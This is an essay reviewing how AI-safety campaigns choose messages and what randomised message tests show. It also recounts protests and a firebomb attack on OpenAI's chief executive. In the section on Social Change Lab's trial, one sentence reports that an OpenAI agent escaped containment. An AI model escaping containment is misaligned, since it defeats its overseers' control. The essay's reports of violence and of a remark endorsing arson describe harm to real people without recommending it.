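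Sherman thinks campaigners should approach people through whatever already worries them. He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and a teenager spends hours with ChatGPT. Each of these gives the family a reason to join a movement, though none concerns extinction. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects such newcomers to understand the problem poorly and overwhelm the movement, and gives the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Leicht similarly fears that popular causes will crowd out existential risk.

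PauseAI's American branch tries to avoid this by welcoming people with any concern about AI, as long as they support its demand for a pause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks a common goal held the climate movement together despite its many disagreements. She doubts that striking screenwriters, opponents of data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence have found one yet.

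Irreplaceable, the group that Alex McCoy helped to found, demands a "freeze" on AI. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March, Stop the AI Race and the environmental group Food & Water Watch among the partners in its October walkout. Protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about water and unelected technology companies, but the group's sign-up page also raised extinction, quoting someone who put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to the December march in London, listed surveillance, misinformation, copyright and environmental damage but did not mention extinction. Pull The Plug describes its founders as ordinary people worried about their industries, communities and environment, so its campaign is a related cause rather than a safety campaign that lost its focus.

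The turnout figures do not clearly favour either approach. McCoy had told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that talk of extinction would not. Yet his group's walkout drew about two dozen people to OpenAI, and dozens at a college near New York, as News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported. If all 50 or so sites drew two dozen, the total would be about 1,200, close to the turnout at one PauseAI rally a month later. This rough comparison is unreliable because the walkout was on a Tuesday and the rally on a Saturday.

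Of the issues that draw the public to AI safety, children's safety may have the best record of producing laws. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to her death, and her father's campaign helped build support for the Online Safety Act. Britain has since extended the Act to AI chatbots, which shows that a law prompted by one visible harm can grow, but it does not address how developers train or test their most powerful models. AI companies can also use the issue of children's safety. Several child-safety groups left an American coalition on children and AI when they discovered that OpenAI was funding it.

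### Alarm and violence

Some people worry that warnings of extinction will provoke attacks on people who build AI. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat reportedly made by a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

Someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a firebomb between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a suspect, a 20-year-old man, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 times on PauseAI's chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, along with intimidation and harassment. Within two days police also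 arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone, and that no lawful action can stop them, may conclude that violence would save lives. In the podcast remarks that ended his job at the Center for AI Safety, Sherman had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned of the risk.

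One case cannot establish that warnings about extinction cause violence. Even if the suspect is guilty and believed such warnings, millions of others have heard them and attacked nobody. Many of the strangers who cheered the attack online seemed angry at powerful executives, and some people had also celebrated the 2024 killing of a health-insurance executive, which had nothing to do with AI. Attacks are also too rare for statistics to settle the question soon. If they occurred at random, averaging one a year, about a quarter of years would have two or more.

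Transformer argues that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate change has millions of contributors and unfolds over decades, while campaigners against superintelligence often blame a handful of named people and say that little time remains.

The article also argues that political organising gives angry people a lawful outlet, and that they would have fewer such outlets if AI safety groups stayed silent. That is plausible, though the suspect had apparently found a lawful group and could have joined its campaigns. His 34 messages in two years were a much weaker tie than working with other people towards a goal, so his case is poor evidence either way.

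Rogers warns that violence can bring down a whole movement by discrediting everyone in it, but she thinks that nonviolent disruptive protest sometimes helps moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, yet her organisation credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. This clearly separates it from people who threaten executives, but it also gives up the publicity that arrests brought to the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement.

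## Experiments on which messages persuade and mobilise

Protest turnout cannot show whether campaigners should talk about extinction or jobs, because each group picks its own message, date and supporters. Message tests avoid most of this problem because researchers choose who sees which message. In two recent tests, extinction came last among the harms of AI, but ControlAI has won over lawmakers by talking about it.

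### Eleven harms and a petition

The most direct evidence on what moves people to act comes from a randomised trial that Social Change Lab published in March 2026. It preregistered the trial, recording its plan before collecting the data. The 3,467 participants, all British adults, read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The trial compared 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction.

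Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), which carries Social Change Lab's own summary, adds that people mentioned job loss more often than any other harm when they were not prompted. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety.

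These scores are relative to the environmental text, which scored 100 because it moved people most, though it did not move everybody. The extinction text's score of 14 does not mean it had no effect. Suppose the index measures how far each text raised willingness to act above the level in a control group, and the environmental text raised it from 20% to 30%. The extinction text would then have raised it by 1.4 percentage points, to 21.4%. In a country with 50 million adults, that small effect would amount to 700,000 more people willing to act.

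By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants, or at least 867 people, had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signatures are better evidence than promises to act, though signing takes little effort. The total covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show which text produced the most signatures.

The trial was probably too small to rank all 11 harms reliably by signatures alone. If the researchers divided people equally among 11 arguments and a control group, each group had about 290 members. With a quarter of them signing, chance could easily produce a gap of seven percentage points between two groups. An index that combines several questions would vary less by chance, but the order of harms ranked next to each other would still be less reliable than the gap between first and last.

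The finding about anger is weaker than the ranking, because nobody randomly assigned people to feel angry. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may be both angrier about AI and more willing to sign a petition.

News can also change how messages rank. Social Change Lab noticed that anger about children's safety rose sharply in people's written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was getting the most attention. The trial came out four months before OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment, so a text about losing control of AI might do better now.

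### Picking a winner and a loser

Trippenbach and colleagues used a different method and also found that extinction came last. They wanted to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 American adults compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

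Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Market researchers use this method, maximum difference scaling, because people asked to rate messages one at a time often rate them all highly. The forced choice prevents that, but a respondent must name one message as the least compelling even if all four on the screen made her want to phone her senator. The test had no control group, so it cannot show whether any of the messages made people more willing to act.

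Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one sentence, in which the speaker said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that sentence, people chose the theme as best about as often as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but three sentences about extinction are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about it.

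In both tests, messages about jobs mobilised people better than messages about extinction. The results differ on how well the jobs messages did, perhaps because the tests compared them with different alternatives. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message about the environment, which did best in Britain, and Social Change Lab did not test one about children and AI companions. Neither test can show whether an American parent would act more readily over the local water supply or over a child's AI companion.

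Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give reason to doubt that the top-ranked message, about jobs, would lead people to act. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Someone with that view could choose the jobs message in every round and never write to a politician about it.

### Three proposed barriers

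Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. They take all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of their own mortality by clinging to what they already believe, so they may dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" without thinking about it. If reminders of death repel people, some repel them less than others. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better than messages about extinction, and the focus groups who responded strongly to the theme of children kept mentioning teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

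People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they expect steady growth even when something keeps doubling. If a quantity doubles every month, it is 4,096 times larger after a year, but someone who expects it to grow by the same amount each month will guess 13 times. A listener who makes this mistake about AI will think dangerous systems are further away than the speaker does. This could explain why people see no urgency, but it explains less well why they would reject a short message that makes no forecast.

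People engage with and remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot. A takeover by superintelligence is harder to relate to because nobody has lived through one, and the nearest examples come from films.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample to this third barrier. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson of the AI Safety Awareness Project argues that nuclear war was an abstract fear for policymakers in the 1950s until mass movements made it a crisis the public cared about, and that this pressure led to treaties. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was never so remote, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombing of their own cities. Both accounts are plausible, and a few historical cases cannot decide between them, particularly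 when a campaigner has chosen those cases from movements that succeeded.

Wilson's pilot study had only 100 participants, which is enough to check whether people understand the questions but too few to compare messages. Even if Wilson had divided them into just two groups of 50, a gap of almost 20 percentage points between the groups could have been luck.

Researchers could test the third barrier directly by comparing two versions of the same warning. One would describe superintelligence in general, and the other would describe how losing control of AI might first affect the reader's own hospital or bank. If the local version did much better, campaigners could keep talking about extinction but would need to explain it differently.

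### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Many critics of AI safety fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, an idea called the distraction hypothesis. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called stories about existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this editorial.

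The best test of this idea is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks, a second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

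Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about as much as if a quarter of the participants had each moved up by one point. Participants still considered immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, more likely than existential ones.

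The table shows how the same headlines changed participants' views of immediate harms. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the changes should be negative.

| Question about immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter if they happened? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

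Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and only the first +0.18 remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing that many. Without the correction, about three of the 69 effects would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none were real.

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that favours the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The published figures for that experiment are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely, at least within a few minutes of reading.

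*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the study, notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results. Any bias Hoes had was probably against the finding, which makes the finding more credible.

Critics can still argue that institutions get distracted even if individuals do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented social and environmental harms. Foundations have limited money and ministers have limited time for AI, so what they spend on one risk is unavailable for others. A survey experiment cannot test whether institutions get distracted. Tracking how grants and parliamentary time shifted after the 2023 extinction statement could, though other events that year,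 including the spread of ChatGPT, would complicate the comparison.

### Explaining the human part in AI

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) focuses more on how people understand AI than on whether they will join a campaign. The institute, a non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, ran tests with 8,255 people. It recommends that communicators distinguish AI from human intelligence, explain that people take part in every step of making and using AI, and give concrete examples of harm to communities, especially marginalised ones. It reasons that people who see the human choices behind AI will also see that they can influence it and understand how human bias gets into it.

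This advice could make loss of control harder to explain. Many newcomers already believe that programmers write everything an AI system does, and a message that stresses human involvement at every step may confirm that belief. Human involvement is compatible with loss of control, because people choose the data, the training method and whether to release a model, but do not write the behaviour that results. A communicator can explain bias by describing those choices alone, but explaining misalignment also requires saying that people do not write the behaviour.

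### Worry is a poor guide to action

The message that worries people most may not be the one that makes them act. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) concluded from this research that weapons were also the issue most likely to prompt protests. But environmental harms came first when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, and job losses came first when people named a harm unprompted.

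An issue can worry fewer people than another and still move more people to act. Suppose 60% of people worry about autonomous weapons and one in twenty of them would act, while 30% worry about a data centre and one in five of them would act. Then 3% of the population would act on autonomous weapons and 6% on the data centre. People might be more likely to act on a data centre because they can appeal to their local council about it, which they cannot do about autonomous weapons.

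People are also bad at predicting which messages will move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Facebook advertisements, run with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, with more than 350,000 users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but in the trial urgent commands alongside pictures of climate damage worked best.

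This is a serious problem for Trippenbach and colleagues' test, which relied on people's own judgement of what would move them. It also affects the measures of willingness in Social Change Lab's trial, though not the signatures. The climate trial was limited in a different way, because clicking on an advertisement takes much less commitment than attending a meeting.

A message can also change people's feelings without changing what they do. In another climate experiment, 1,654 American parents read either a factual report or an AI-generated letter from the future, written for some of them as if by their own child. Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on donations or support for climate policies. Extinction headlines might do the same. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a petition to sign, but their main results concern beliefs,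 so the rise in concern they found is not evidence that anyone became more willing to act.

### Who ran the tests

Most of the organisations behind these tests have a stake in how people talk about AI.

| Test | People | Who ran it | What they argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab's trial | 3,467 | A research group that advises social movements | Organising against data centres |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Staff of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations | Mobilising the public through everyday harms |
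| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Political scientists at the University of Zurich | A balanced understanding of AI's risks |
| FrameWorks Institute | 8,255 | A non-profit that studies communication | Treating AI regulation as a matter of social justice |
| *Effective AI Outreach* | 100 | Noah Wilson | More public outreach about AI risk |

Social Change Lab's result is convenient for one of its funders. Its funding application on Manifund listed Climate Emergency Fund among its donors over the previous year. The article in Waging Nonviolence reports that this fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups working on data centres and AI, and urges other foundations to follow. Preregistration makes it harder to tilt the analysis, but it can't ensure that the researchers wrote all 11 texts equally well. An outside group could check for this by having supporters of each cause write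 the text about the harm that concerns them.

Trippenbach and colleagues' result for extinction is harder to attribute to bias, because they take the risk seriously and want policies that would reduce it. They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that such campaigns might lead only to age limits on chatbots. They did not ask people what laws they would demand, so their message test cannot help determine which outcome is more likely.

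The tests mostly measured people's first reactions. Trippenbach and colleagues, like Hoes and Gilardi, report answers from a single survey, with no later follow-up.

None of the five tests focused on professionals either. The main exception is Field's small experiment with AI researchers, in which short readings had no clear effect. A civil servant or a judge may respond quite differently from the average online panel member, because their job could involve acting on the subject.

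### Why extinction may work on lawmakers

ControlAI opens its briefings with the risk of extinction, and about half of the British lawmakers it has briefed have gone on to support its campaign. This can be consistent with the message tests, where the extinction message came last out of 11, because a message can rank last and still persuade some people. The briefings show that a warning about extinction can succeed, but ControlAI has not published a comparison with similar lawmakers who heard about jobs or children instead, so it is unclear whether another message would work better.

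Still, half is a high rate for a message that finished last with the public, and at least four differences might explain it.

ControlAI's advisers have 45 minutes with a listener, while a participant in a message test may see one sentence. The listener has time to ask how extinction could happen and work through the missing steps, but a reader who can't ask may just move on. Long conversations can affect behaviour. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI models raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But those conversations were not about AI risk, and the figure does not show how much a written text would have achieved.

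*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some evidence about longer exposure to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In March 2026, people at Harvard attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing this risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%.

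Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. This fits the idea that newcomers learn something from a long event, but someone who arrives with an estimate of 95% has little room to raise it. The survey had no comparison group, and people who spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. It measured beliefs, not whether the newcomers did anything afterwards.

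The authority of the scientists and company heads ControlAI cites may also help persuade politicians. A politician can point to those names if a colleague laughs, while a member of the public needs that protection less. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about jobs and children that described a risk did better than ones that appealed to consensus. This result is slight evidence against authority as a general explanation, though the test only showed the public single sentences.

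Self-selection probably explains some of the difference. ControlAI calculates its rate from lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, whereas survey companies pay their panel members to answer whatever questions they are shown. If one in five invited lawmakers accepted, and half of those signed, the rate among all invited lawmakers would be 10%.

Finally, ControlAI makes a different request, which may explain part of the gap. Signing a statement that asks for binding regulation is routine for a lawmaker, who can also do more about AI afterwards. An ordinary person who reads that AI might kill everyone may reasonably doubt that a letter would make a difference. But the request is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Social Change Lab also asked people to sign a petition for regulation, and more than a quarter did.

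### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could test the four explanations together. There are too few national legislators for this, but Britain has thousands of local councillors and civil servants. Suppose 1,600 of them agreed to spend an hour on a policy issue, for a fee, without knowing in advance which issue it would be. The researcher would then make four random choices for each person:

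1. The subject is either extinction or harm to children from chatbots.
2. The person either reads one page or talks to an adviser for 45 minutes.
3. The material either names eminent experts who share the concern or names nobody.
4. The person is asked either to sign a general statement or to write to a minister about a particular bill.

These choices produce 16 versions with about 100 people in each. That is enough because every comparison uses all the participants. To learn whether conversations work better than pages, for example, the researcher would compare the 800 people who had a conversation with the 800 who read a page.

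The useful result is how the gap between the extinction and children messages changes. If the children message did 15 percentage points better on paper but the two did equally well in conversation, time would be the best explanation for ControlAI's success. If the gap closed only when the material named experts, the best explanation would be authority, and if it closed only for the general statement, it would be the easy request. With about a quarter of people acting, the gap would have to change by roughly nine points before the researcher could rule out luck, so the experiment might miss a modest effect.

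To test for self-selection, the researcher could also show everyone a list of possible briefings before revealing the subject, and ask which they would accept in an ordinary week. If the extinction briefing worked well on people who would have chosen it and badly on the rest, ControlAI's rate would be due in large part to who comes to its meetings.

The conversations would take 600 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one adviser. An organisation that already holds such meetings as its regular work could manage this. Advisers would have to brief people on both subjects, and preferably some of them would care more about children's safety than extinction, since a speaker's conviction might otherwise decide the result. Three months later, the researcher could ask the participants which problems they thought most urgent, without mentioning AI, and check how many had written to the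 minister.
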